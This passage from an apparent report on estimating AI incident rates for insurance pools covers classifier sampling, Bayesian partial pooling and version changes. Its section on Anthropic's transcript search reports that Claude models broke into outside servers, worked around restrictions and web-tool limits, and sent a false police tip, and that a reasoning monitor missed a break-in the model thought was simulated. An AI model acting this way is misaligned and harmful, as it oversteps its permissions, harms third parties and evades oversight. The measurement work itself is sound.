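Measuring rates would be harder for an AI pool. Software can check whether an aircraft was 20 knots too fast, but deciding whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm takes judgement. FOQA also mainly measures the precursors of accidents, such as bad approaches, which are comparable to near misses in AI and common enough to count.

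### Finding five failures in a million conversations

False alarms are an even bigger problem in raw logs than in an incident database, because failures make up a far smaller share of what the classifier reads. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in five of every million conversations, and a firm samples a million conversations. If its classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, it will catch about four failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

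| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No failure | 1,000 | 998,995 | 999,995 |
| Total | 1,004 | 998,996 | 1,000,000 |

If the firm submitted all 1,004 flags as incidents, its failure rate would look about 200 times too high. Reviewers therefore read the flagged conversations, reject 1,000 and confirm four. Dividing by the sensitivity allows for the failure that the classifier missed:

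**estimated rate = confirmed failures / (sensitivity × conversations sampled) = 4 / (0.80 × 1,000,000) = 5 per million**

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four confirmed failures, a count consistent with an average of anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 confirmed failures per million conversations. Dividing these limits by 0.80 gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 13 per million. To know the rate to within about 20%, the firm would need around 100 confirmed failures, which means sampling 25 million conversations and reading more than 25,000 flags. At two minutes per flag, the reading would take over 800 hours.

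The reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly confirm just one in 200 false alarms, they add five failures that never happened, and the estimate rises from 5 to 11 per million. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether chatbot responses were desirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. They would presumably agree more often about obvious false alarms, but a second person should still check every confirmed failure.

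Sensitivity is even harder to measure. Only about one in a million of the unflagged conversations contains a failure, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Finding none would show only that the classifier misses fewer than about 300 failures per million conversations, which is 60 times the true failure rate.

Testing the classifier on known failures is better. If it flags 40 of 50 failures that customers reported independently, its sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. As with capture-recapture, if the same failures are easy for both customers and the classifier to detect, the true sensitivity would be below 80% and the true failure rate higher than the estimate.

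### Correcting for errors without reading the flags

The earlier correction for mislabeled deletions applied a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

**true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

The formula works well for common failures. Suppose an agent makes a minor error in 2,000 of 100,000 tasks. The classifier, with the same error rates as before, flags 1,600 of the errors and 98 other tasks, or 1.698% of all tasks. The formula gives (0.01698 − 0.001) / (0.80 − 0.001), which is 2%. If the firm thought the false-positive rate was 0.9 per 1,000 instead of 1 per 1,000, it would estimate 2,012 errors, which is only 0.6% too high.

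The same mistake makes the estimate useless for the chatbot with five dangerous failures per million conversations.

| Assumed false positives per 1,000 | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 130 |
| 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.1 | −120 |

Even if the false-positive rate were known exactly, the number of false alarms in a million conversations would usually vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060, which can move the estimate by almost 80 per million in either direction. The formula is therefore unsuitable when false alarms greatly outnumber real failures, and reviewers have to read the flagged conversations.

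It can also give wrong answers for common failures if the error rates come from a different kind of log. A classifier that a firm tested on short English conversations might miss far more failures in Thai conversations or in agent tasks that last for hours.

### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from automated monitoring. OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in 2025. Anthropic estimated upper limits on how often its model Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved in several ways. These limits appear in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card.

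| Developer | What it counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
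| OpenAI | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic | Getting around a restriction | Completions | Below 0.01% |
| Anthropic | Raising the permissions of a subagent (a helper agent) | Completions | Below 0.01% |
| Anthropic | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Completions | Below 0.0002% |
| Anthropic | Unauthorised transfer of data | Completions | Below 0.0002% |

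Some figures from the same company can be combined. OpenAI's three message rates have a common denominator, but one message can show several signs, so the share of messages showing at least one is between 0.05% and 0.09% if the estimates are right. Anthropic's four limits add up to about 204 events per million completions.

OpenAI's two figures on suicide can't be combined even with each other. The figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

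The two companies' figures can't be pooled, because OpenAI measured the condition of users and Anthropic measured the behaviour of a model. Even if both had counted the same failure, the units would be a problem, because a rate per completion can be very different from a rate per task. For example, if an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task and gets around a restriction in 0.01% of completions, it will do so in about 2% of tasks, assuming the events are independent.

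OpenAI also measured how its models behaved, but published only a relative change for real conversations. It estimated that recent improvements had cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, which could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. It published absolute scores for its tests, but it chose hard cases for them and says the error rates do not represent average use.

The figures for distress are also uncertain. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. OpenAI doesn't state the system's sensitivity or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't apply Rogan and Gladen's correction or check whether OpenAI made a similar one.

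### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

In October 2026, Anthropic published the results of a search for failures in its own records, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company's Claude models had done four kinds of things that nobody intended:

- run commands on outside servers by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites
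- worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own web tool

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. Anthropic started with hacking tests in which internet access should have been off. It then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. After finding none, it searched for milder cases. The review was still going on in October, when Anthropic was extending it to a much larger set of transcripts and to its own everyday use of Claude.

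Readers cannot calculate a rate from the October report. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs with these behaviours.

Anthropic did publish numbers for its search for more serious incidents. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests and found three break-ins into real systems, across six runs. The AI agent that did the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in that set, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

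The two searches give very different rates, assuming that each run produced one transcript.

| Search | Runs with a break-in | Transcripts | Runs per million transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 6 | 141,000 | 43 |
| Wider search | 7 | 481 million | 0.015 |

The first rate is about 3,000 times the second, mostly because few transcripts in the wider search offered a chance to break in. A better denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the internet was open, but Anthropic's search shows that a firm may not know this number. Before drawing a random sample, a firm needs a complete list of the logs it could sample from. It would also be wrong to divide the milder cases from October by 481 million, because the wider search targeted severe ones.

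Some of the failures went unnoticed for months. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The 20 visa applications that Hoefer describes dated from May and August. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months.

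Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip either until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. A pool that relied on victims' reports would probably never have included it, even though its text was in Anthropic's logs all along. Firms could find such cases sooner by sampling their logs every week or month instead of searching them after a scandal.

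Anthropic could still calculate a rate for this type of failure. The model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so the exposure would be the number of runs that reached a page with a form. Anthropic would also have to decide which submissions count as failures. Bot Mutiny notes that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

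Later counts of such failures will probably be lower even if the models don't improve, because Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. This removes most of the opportunities for these failures to occur.

### What the logs leave out

A log records what a system did, but often not what happened afterwards. It can show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether anyone took it. Reviewers also can't detect some errors from the log alone. When an AI note-taker falsely recorded that a patient had used psychedelic mushrooms, the entry looked like any other, and a reviewer could recognise the error only by comparing the entry with the consultation.

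The log also has to record more than the conversation. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that sometimes gives generic advice because a request limit stops it from looking up the customer's orders. A reviewer who saw only the conversation might judge the advice acceptable and miss the failed request.

Privacy restricts which logs a firm can sample. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Leaving these customers out can bias the estimated rate. If they account for 40% of tasks and have 15 failures per million tasks, while everyone else has five, the true overall rate is nine per million, but the estimate from the sample would be five.

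It would be better if these customers ran the classifier on their own tasks and reviewed the flags themselves, then submitted only the counts. If the developer instead ran the classifier as the tasks happened and kept only the number of flags, nobody could read the flagged tasks afterward. The developer would then have to rely on Rogan and Gladen's formula, which doesn't work for rare failures.

A firm that keeps its transcripts may still lack a complete record of what its classifiers flagged. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were not working during about 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so a count of flags from those exchanges would have been zero whatever the contractors had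 asked. A pool should therefore sample raw transcripts rather than lists of past flags.

Open-weight models have no central log. Companies that host them can sample their own traffic, but people who want to misuse a model have an obvious reason to run it on their own computers. A misuse rate estimated from hosted traffic would therefore probably be too low.

Differences between classifiers distort comparisons between firms. If one firm's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and another's 40%, the second firm will confirm half as many failures even if both have the same true failure rate. Dividing each firm's confirmed failures by its classifier's sensitivity corrects this only if both firms know those sensitivities accurately. A shared classifier would help, but it could still be more sensitive to failures in one firm's products than in another's, so each firm would have to test it on its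 own logs.

A few known failures are not enough to measure a classifier's sensitivity precisely. Anthropic found that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three break-ins it studied in depth. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%.

Classifiers may also be least sensitive to the most worrying failures. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the break-in that concerned the company most. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring. Reviewers should therefore also test classifiers on the model's actions without its reasoning.

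To deter misreporting by firms, an outside auditor could draw the sample, check that the list of logs is complete and review some of the rejected flags. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts for an investigation of the four break-ins, including transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. A pool could ask its members for similar access on a regular schedule.

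## Calculating a pooled rate

A pool can calculate rates once it has each firm's incident count and exposure, whether from reports or sampled logs. Suppose three firms submit a year of data on agents that do similar work.

| Firm | Reported incidents | Tasks | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 million | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 5 million | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 1 million | 0 |

Assume for now that every firm reports all its incidents. There are three ways to estimate the firms' rates.

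*No pooling* estimates each firm's rate from its own data alone. An insurer using these estimates would charge B's customers twice as much per task as A's, and C's customers nothing. But chance could easily explain these differences. If all three firms had the same true rate, C would have about a 72% chance of a year without incidents, and B would have about a 22% chance of three or more.

*Complete pooling* divides the firms' total incidents by their total tasks and assigns the resulting rate to every firm. The firms had 15 incidents in 46 million tasks, so the rate is 0.33 per million. This figure is more stable, but it hides any real difference between a careful firm and a careless one. It also mostly reflects A's rate, because A performed 87% of the tasks.

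*Partial pooling* estimates each firm's rate from both its own data and the group's. The more data a firm has, the more its estimate depends on that data.

### The model

The usual model for partial pooling has two layers. In the lower layer, each firm's number of reports follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur if they happen independently at a constant average rate. The distribution's mean is the firm's exposure × reporting probability × true rate.

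In the upper layer, the firms' true rates follow a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve that covers only positive numbers. Its two parameters are a shape *a* and a rate *b*, which is measured here in millions of tasks and is not an incident rate. The average of the firms' true rates is a/b, and their variance is a/b². With a = 2 and b = 5, the average is 0.4 incidents per million tasks, and 95% of firms have a true rate between about 0.05 and 1.1.

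Bayes' theorem combines the two layers. Let λ be a firm's true rate, n its number of reports, and m its exposure multiplied by its reporting probability:

1. Before anyone sees the firm's data, the gamma distribution gives each possible λ a weight proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ).
2. If the true rate is λ, the probability of n reports is proportional to λ^n × e^(−mλ).
3. Multiplying the two gives λ^(a + n − 1) × e^(−(b + m)λ).

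The result is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + m in place of b. Its average is the estimate for the firm:

**estimated rate = (a + n) / (b + exposure × reporting probability)**

In effect, every firm starts with two imaginary incidents in 5 million imaginary tasks, and then adds its real ones.

| Firm | Calculation | Estimate per million | Weight on the firm's own data | 95% interval |
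|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 / 45 | 0.31 | 89% | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| B | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.16 to 1.02 |
| C | 2 / 6 | 0.33 | 17% | 0.04 to 0.93 |

The weight on a firm's own data is m / (b + m). For firm B, it is 5 / 10, so the estimate is halfway between B's own rate of 0.60 and the group average of 0.40.

The intervals overlap so much that ranking the firms would be misleading. Under this model, there is a 78% chance that B's true rate is higher than A's. C's estimate is slightly higher than A's, but the chance that C's true rate is higher is only 46%, because a small chance of a very high rate raises C's average.

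An insurer also needs to know how bad next year could be. If B performs another 5 million tasks, the model predicts 2.5 incidents on average. An insurer that treated B's rate of 0.50 as certain would calculate a 4% chance of six or more incidents. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate raises this to nearly 8%, because the forecast then follows a *negative binomial* distribution, which is wider than a Poisson distribution with the same average.

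### Choosing a and b

*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) describes two ways to choose the gamma distribution when modelling banks' operational losses. An expert can give a best guess of the average rate and a range that should contain the true rate with a probability of two thirds. Alternatively, analysts can estimate the distribution from many firms' data by measuring how much the firms' observed rates vary and subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce. They attribute the rest to real differences between the firms.

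This calculation fails for A, B and C. Their observed rates have a variance of 0.09, but chance alone would produce about 0.12, mainly because C has so few tasks. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a negative number, which the method replaces with zero. The data are therefore no evidence that the firms differ, and the method uses complete pooling. The values a = 2 and b = 5 would have to come from a larger group of firms or from experts.

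The choice matters most for the smallest firm. The three rows of the next table have the same assumed average rate of 0.4 per million, but they differ in how similar the firms are.

| Assumption about the firms | a | b | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| As in the example | 2 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Very similar | 20 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

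C's estimate triples between the first row and the last, while A's rises by less than a fifth. A pool should publish a table like this with its estimates so an insurer can see which ones depend mainly on the assumption.

The model also assumes that, before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect one firm's failure rate to be higher than another's. If C's agents handle medical records and the others' agents book travel, moving C's estimate towards the group average makes little sense. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which uses the same model to estimate how often power sources disconnect from the grid, avoids this problem by giving each of six technologies its own gamma distribution. An AI pool could do the same for each type of agent, such as coding agents or shopping agents. But each type would then include fewer firms, which would make its a and b harder to estimate.

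A single gamma distribution can also understate the rate of a firm that really is far worse than the rest, because it pulls extreme records towards the average on the assumption that they are partly bad luck. Researchers who look for suspicious patterns in drug-reaction reports often combine two gamma distributions instead, according to *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025). In an AI pool, one distribution could describe ordinary firms and the other a small group with much higher rates. A firm with a terrible record would then probably belong to the second group, so its estimate would fall much less.

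### When one firm misses most of its incidents

Suppose an audit finds that A reports only a quarter of its incidents, while B and C report all of theirs. A's 40 million tasks then count as 10 million, because full reporting would have produced 12 reports from 10 million tasks.

| Firm | If all firms report everything | If A reports a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 / 45 = 0.31 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
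| B | 5 / 10 = 0.50 | 5 / 10 = 0.50 |
| C | 2 / 6 = 0.33 | 2 / 6 = 0.33 |

A's estimate goes from the lowest to the highest, although none of the counts has changed. The completely pooled rate also rises, from 0.33 to 0.94 (15 / 16) per million. If analysts had estimated a and b from uncorrected reports, they would have to recalculate them, which would also change the estimates for B and C.

More reports and exposure data cannot solve this problem, because the reporting probability cannot be determined from them alone. If A's reporting probability could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, its estimate could be anywhere from 1.56 (at 10%) to 0.56 (at 50%). An audit or a search of sampled logs could narrow that range, but another year of reports would hardly do so.

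The pool should therefore publish a range for A that reflects both the uncertainty about its reporting and the chance variation in its count. If the pool assumed that A reported every incident, it would reward A for missing some.

### What zero incidents show

C's record of no incidents looks impressive, but it's weak evidence. If the true rate is λ per million tasks, the chance of seeing no incidents in n million tasks is e^(−nλ). This falls to 5% when nλ is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore:

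**upper bound ≈ 3 / n**

C performed 1 million tasks, so its true rate could be as high as 3 per million, about nine times the pooled rate. C would need about 9 million tasks without an incident to show with the same confidence that its rate was below the pooled rate of 0.33 per million. A single incident would raise the upper bound from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n.

This assumes that C would have noticed and reported any incident. If it reports only one in ten incidents, the bound is 30 per million. A firm with no monitoring would always report zero, so its record would not rule out any rate.

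Partial pooling lowers the bound for C from 3 to 0.79 per million. Most of the improvement comes from the other firms, since the gamma distribution without any data from C would give a bound of 0.95. Adding C's own million tasks lowers it only to 0.79. An insurer that doubts C resembles the other firms should use the bound of 3.

Treating zero recorded failures as a failure rate of zero can also distort a total. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* calls this physically unreasonable for power sources, because a source with no recorded failures in four years would drop out of the risk calculation however large it was. Partial pooling gave wind farms with no recorded failures a small positive rate. The estimate for a source with 53 failures depended almost entirely on its own record.

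### How banks combine their own losses with other banks'

Actuaries have long used this method in insurance and call it *credibility theory*. The weight on a firm's own data is its *credibility*. Banks took up the method because the Basel II rules let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for operational losses, though regulators have since abandoned that approach. The models had to combine a bank's own losses, relevant losses from other banks, experts' views of what might go wrong, and factors such as the quality of the bank's controls. Data on other banks' losses came from commercial databases or consortia such as ORX.

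A bank's own records can be very misleading about how often rare losses happen. Shevchenko and Wüthrich give the example of a loss that happens once in 100 years on average. If a bank started collecting data two years ago and the loss has happened since, the rate in its own data is one loss every two years, which is 50 times the true rate.

*Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) explains that banks often dealt with this by averaging their own rate with the industry's, using a weight picked by an expert. Similarly, the 2026 OWASP ranking of AI security risks gives 75% of the weight to an expert vote and 25% to incident data, according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Three risks are ranked by the vote alone because the data could not measure them properly. A fixed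 weight is simple, but it treats a risk with five recorded incidents the same as one with 500. In the Poisson-gamma model, the weight depends on the amount of data.

*The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) extended the model to include expert opinion. In its example, the industry average is 0.5 losses a year, and two thirds of banks have a rate between 0.25 and 0.75. An expert at one bank thinks its rate is 0.7. The researchers simulated 15 years of losses for this bank at a true rate of 0.6, and by chance the first four years had no losses.

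The table applies their formulas to those simulated losses.

| Years of data | Losses so far | Bank's own data only | With industry data | With industry data and the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The industry data and the expert's guess help most in the early years, when the bank has been lucky and its own data suggest there is no risk. After 15 years, all three estimates are close to 0.6, and including the expert's guess makes the estimate slightly less accurate. An expert who guessed 0.4 would also have helped after four years, by raising the estimate from 0.32 to 0.38.

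The example is weak evidence because it simulates only one bank, and it favours the method because the true rate lies between the industry average and the expert's guess. The model also assumes that the expert is unbiased and forms an opinion without looking at the bank's losses. Lambrigger and colleagues say that perhaps only the regulator could recognise a bias, because only the regulator sees the whole market. For AI, the people who know a system best usually work for its developer, which benefits from a low estimate, so outside testers would be a better choice.

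Banks can also pool data in several layers. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) bases the estimate for each type of risk partly on the bank's average, and the estimate of that average partly on the industry's. In its numerical example, which estimates the size of losses from ten losses for each of ten types of risk, each type's own data get a weight of about 45%, and the bank's average gets the rest. The bank's average gets a weight of 78% against the industry's. An AI pool could use the same layers, with types of task in place of types of risk. A developer with little data on agents that make payments would then base its estimate for them partly on its other agents, which may share a model and safeguards.

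Bühlmann and colleagues thought regulators should ideally calculate the industry figures and give them to every bank. This would suit AI too, because a custodian could publish only a and b for each class of agent, and a firm could then calculate its own estimate without seeing anyone else's record. In a pool of three developers, though, each could still learn a good deal about the others from these two numbers.

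### Incidents with a shared cause

The Poisson distribution assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. AI incidents often violate this assumption, because a single flawed update can cause the same failure for thousands of customers.

Suppose a bad update caused 10 of firm A's 12 incidents in one week, and the other two were unrelated, so A had three independent events. The variance of the incident count is roughly the sum of the squared sizes of the events, which is 10² + 1² + 1² = 102. If all 12 incidents were independent, it would be 12.

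| | 12 independent incidents | One group of 10 and two single incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the count | 12 | 102 |
| Standard error of A's rate of 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weight on A's own data | 89% | 48% |
| Partially pooled estimate | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The variance is 8.5 times what the Poisson distribution implies, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. The table's weights correct for this by multiplying b by 8.5, which assumes that the other firms' incidents are equally clustered. A's 40 million tasks then get about half the weight, and the estimate moves towards the group average.

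The usual alternative to the Poisson distribution is the negative binomial, this time for each firm's own count:

**variance = mean + mean² / k**

A small *k* means that incidents come in large bursts. For A, *k* is about 1.6. The pool could estimate *k* from how much each firm's monthly counts vary. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used a negative binomial model to account for such bursts in 6,639 AI incidents, and also corrected for classification errors. The resulting ranks were so uncertain that most of the 20 categories could have been anywhere in a range of ten or more places.

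When investigators know the causes of incidents, it is better to model those causes directly. The pool would estimate how often a new cause appears and how many incidents each one produces. A had three causes in 40 million tasks, or 0.075 per million, with an average of four incidents each, which gives the same rate of 0.30 incidents per million tasks. Estimating these two numbers separately shows a developer whether to prevent more causes or to catch them sooner. The pool would also need to track how long each cause lasts.

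Incidents would need to be sorted by more than their symptoms. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined faulty programs written by several language models and found that failures that looked different often had the same underlying fault. The faults were also concentrated in particular models. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with one common timeout problem, and the strongest models produced none.

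Different developers' models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

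*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model to the same question, and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Contrary to Kim and colleagues' result, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Averaging the answers of 15 models would have cut the bias almost fourfold if their errors had been independent, but in two of the tests it cut the bias by 4% or less.

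Both studies used test questions, so their correlations can't be used directly to model agent incidents. But they do suggest that ten developers' records contain less independent information than ten unrelated firms' records would. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), by researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, found substantial combined risks when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model.

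The risk of underestimating the failure rate is greatest when many deployers use the same provider. Suppose 100 retailers together have five unrelated incidents in an average year. Each year there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in the provider's model causes one incident at every retailer. The long-run average is ten incidents a year, but in most years the pool sees about five. Five years of data have a 77% chance of containing no shared failure, in which case the pool would underestimate the average by about half. Adding more retailers with the same provider would not lower that chance.

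Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest modelling such *common shocks* separately for banks, as do Bühlmann and colleagues. An AI pool could estimate one rate for failures that affect a single deployer and another for failures of a shared model. This would require data on which provider and version each deployer used, and there would be very few events from which to estimate the second rate. An insurer should therefore add a margin for a shared failure even if the pool has never recorded one.

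### When the model changes before the data arrive

The Poisson-gamma model also assumes that a firm's rate stays constant while the data accumulate. For independent incidents, the relative standard error of a rate is about 1 / √n, so a standard error of 20% requires 25 incidents. At 0.33 incidents per million tasks, observing that many takes about 77 million tasks. Firm A would need almost two years, and all three firms together would need about 20 months. By then, Firm A may have replaced its model several times. Safer systems need even more data, because at 0.1 incidents per million tasks, the same precision requires 250 million tasks.

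Keeping all the old data makes the estimate look precise but can hide a rise in the incident rate. Suppose A releases a new version that has six incidents in its first 5 million tasks, or 1.2 per million, four times the old version's rate. The table shows three ways to treat the old version's 12 incidents and 40 million tasks, assuming full reporting. The last column is the standard error as a share of the estimate.

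| Weight on the old data | Calculation | Estimate per million | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (2 + 12 + 6) / (5 + 40 + 5) | 0.40 | 22% |
| Half | (2 + 6 + 6) / (5 + 20 + 5) | 0.47 | 27% |
| None | (2 + 6) / (5 + 5) | 0.80 | 35% |

If the old data gets full weight, A's estimate rises only to the group average, so the new version does not stand out. Discarding the old data gives a much higher but less certain estimate. Even 0.80 may be too low, because a and b also come from older versions.

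A pool can gradually discount earlier data by halving its weight at each release. If every version performs a similar number of tasks, the weighted total never exceeds about two versions' worth of data. The right discount depends on how much the system changed. A small bug fix may justify keeping nearly all the weight of the old data, while a new model with new tools may justify keeping almost none.

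Another safeguard is to set a minimum level of uncertainty, as some insurance regulators do. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest this because uncertainty in their model shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, which they consider unrealistic when political, economic and legal conditions keep changing. An AI incident pool could set this minimum at a relative standard error of 20%, however many incidents it had.

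The pool could also model versions as a layer below the firm. Each version would have its own rate, which varies around the firm's average. A new version would start with an estimate close to that average and a wide interval, with the width based on how much the firm's earlier versions had differed. As data on the new version accumulated, the estimate would depend more on that data. A firm whose past versions had similar rates would get a narrower interval at launch than one whose rates had varied more.

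*Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) describes a 2010 model by Cai and colleagues that separates a drug's effect from differences between trials. Each trial has its own background rate of adverse events, drawn from a gamma distribution, and the treatment multiplies that rate by some factor. In an AI pool, each firm could have its own background rate of incidents, and a new version or safeguard would multiply it. If several firms adopted the same safeguard, the pool could be used to estimate its average effect even if the firms' background rates were very different.

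The reporting probability also matters less when comparing versions within a firm, because it doesn't affect the ratio of their rates if it stays constant. In the example, the new version accounts for 6 of the 18 incidents but a ninth of the tasks. If the true rate had not changed, the chance that six or more of the incidents would come from the new version is about 1%. This is good evidence that the new version is worse, if the incidents are independent and A did not start monitoring more closely at the same time.

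Comparing the versions requires exposure data for each. Developers often run an old and a new version side by side, and customers may move the easiest work first. If A knows only its total number of tasks, it cannot tell whether the new version's six incidents came from 5 million tasks or 20 million. With 20 million, the new version's rate would be 0.30 per million, the same as the old version's.

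## Testing the rate and deciding what it can be used for

The simplest test of a pooled rate is to use it to predict the next period's reports and then check the prediction. In the previous section's example, firm B had three incidents in 5 million tasks, and partial pooling put its rate at 0.50 per million. If B performs another 5 million tasks, the model gives a 92% chance of zero to five incidents. The chance of nine or more is under 1%, so nine incidents would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the model or has changed at B. But one small firm is a weak test, because the range starts at zero and no count could be surprisingly low.

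A pool can learn more by predicting incident counts for all its members. If it calculates a 90% interval for each of 20 firms, about 18 of the counts should fall inside. If the intervals are right, the chance that 14 or fewer will is only about 1%. Misses in both directions suggest that the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because incidents cluster. If nearly all the misses are in the same direction, the true rates or the reporting have probably changed.

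These predictions can be accurate even when the estimated failure rate is badly wrong. If every firm always reports a tenth of its incidents, the model will predict the number of reports well but understate the true rate tenfold. Comparing the rate with a second source can reveal this, but the source has to be independent, since two collections built on press reports will agree with each other. Suppose the reports imply 0.3 incidents per million tasks, and a search of sampled logs finds three per million. If the gap is similar at every firm, analysts can correct the pooled rate for it. If one firm reports 40% of its incidents and another 2%, the uncorrected reports can't show which firm is safer.

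### Changing the assumptions

Analysts should also check how far an assumption can change before the conclusion does. Suppose a firm reports 50 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 30 in 10 million the next, an apparent improvement of 40%. Three other explanations could account for all of it:

- The firm's reporting probability fell from 50% to 30%.
- The average task became shorter, from ten minutes to six. The firm then had 30 incidents per million agent-hours in both years.
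- The firm started to classify some failures as user error, and this removed 20 incidents from the second year's count.

To use this check, a reader only has to judge whether the reporting probability could plausibly have fallen from 50% to 30%. If it could, the data do not show that the system became safer.

Finally, whoever runs the pool should recalculate the rate leaving out one firm at a time. Suppose five firms each performed 20 million tasks. Four of them had 6, 7, 8 and 9 incidents, and the fifth had 60.

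| Firms included | Incidents | Tasks | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 90 | 100 million | 0.90 |
| All except the firm with 6 | 84 | 80 million | 1.05 |
| All except the firm with 60 | 30 | 80 million | 0.38 |

The pooled rate depends mainly on one firm, so it is a poor starting estimate for a sixth firm. The custodian shouldn't discard the outlier just for being one, because it may be the only member that monitors its agents properly. Nor should the custodian publish this table, since anyone could subtract 30 from 90 to work out one firm's figure. It could instead state whether removing any single firm changes the rate by more than, say, a third.

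### Six uses and the errors they tolerate

A rate that fails one of these checks may still be good enough for some uses. The table lists six, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | Errors that largely cancel | Errors that are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a new type of failure | Unknown exposure, and underreporting that affects all types equally | Publicity about one type of failure, and duplicate reports |
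| Tracking one firm over time | Constant underreporting | Changes in monitoring, definitions or the type of work |
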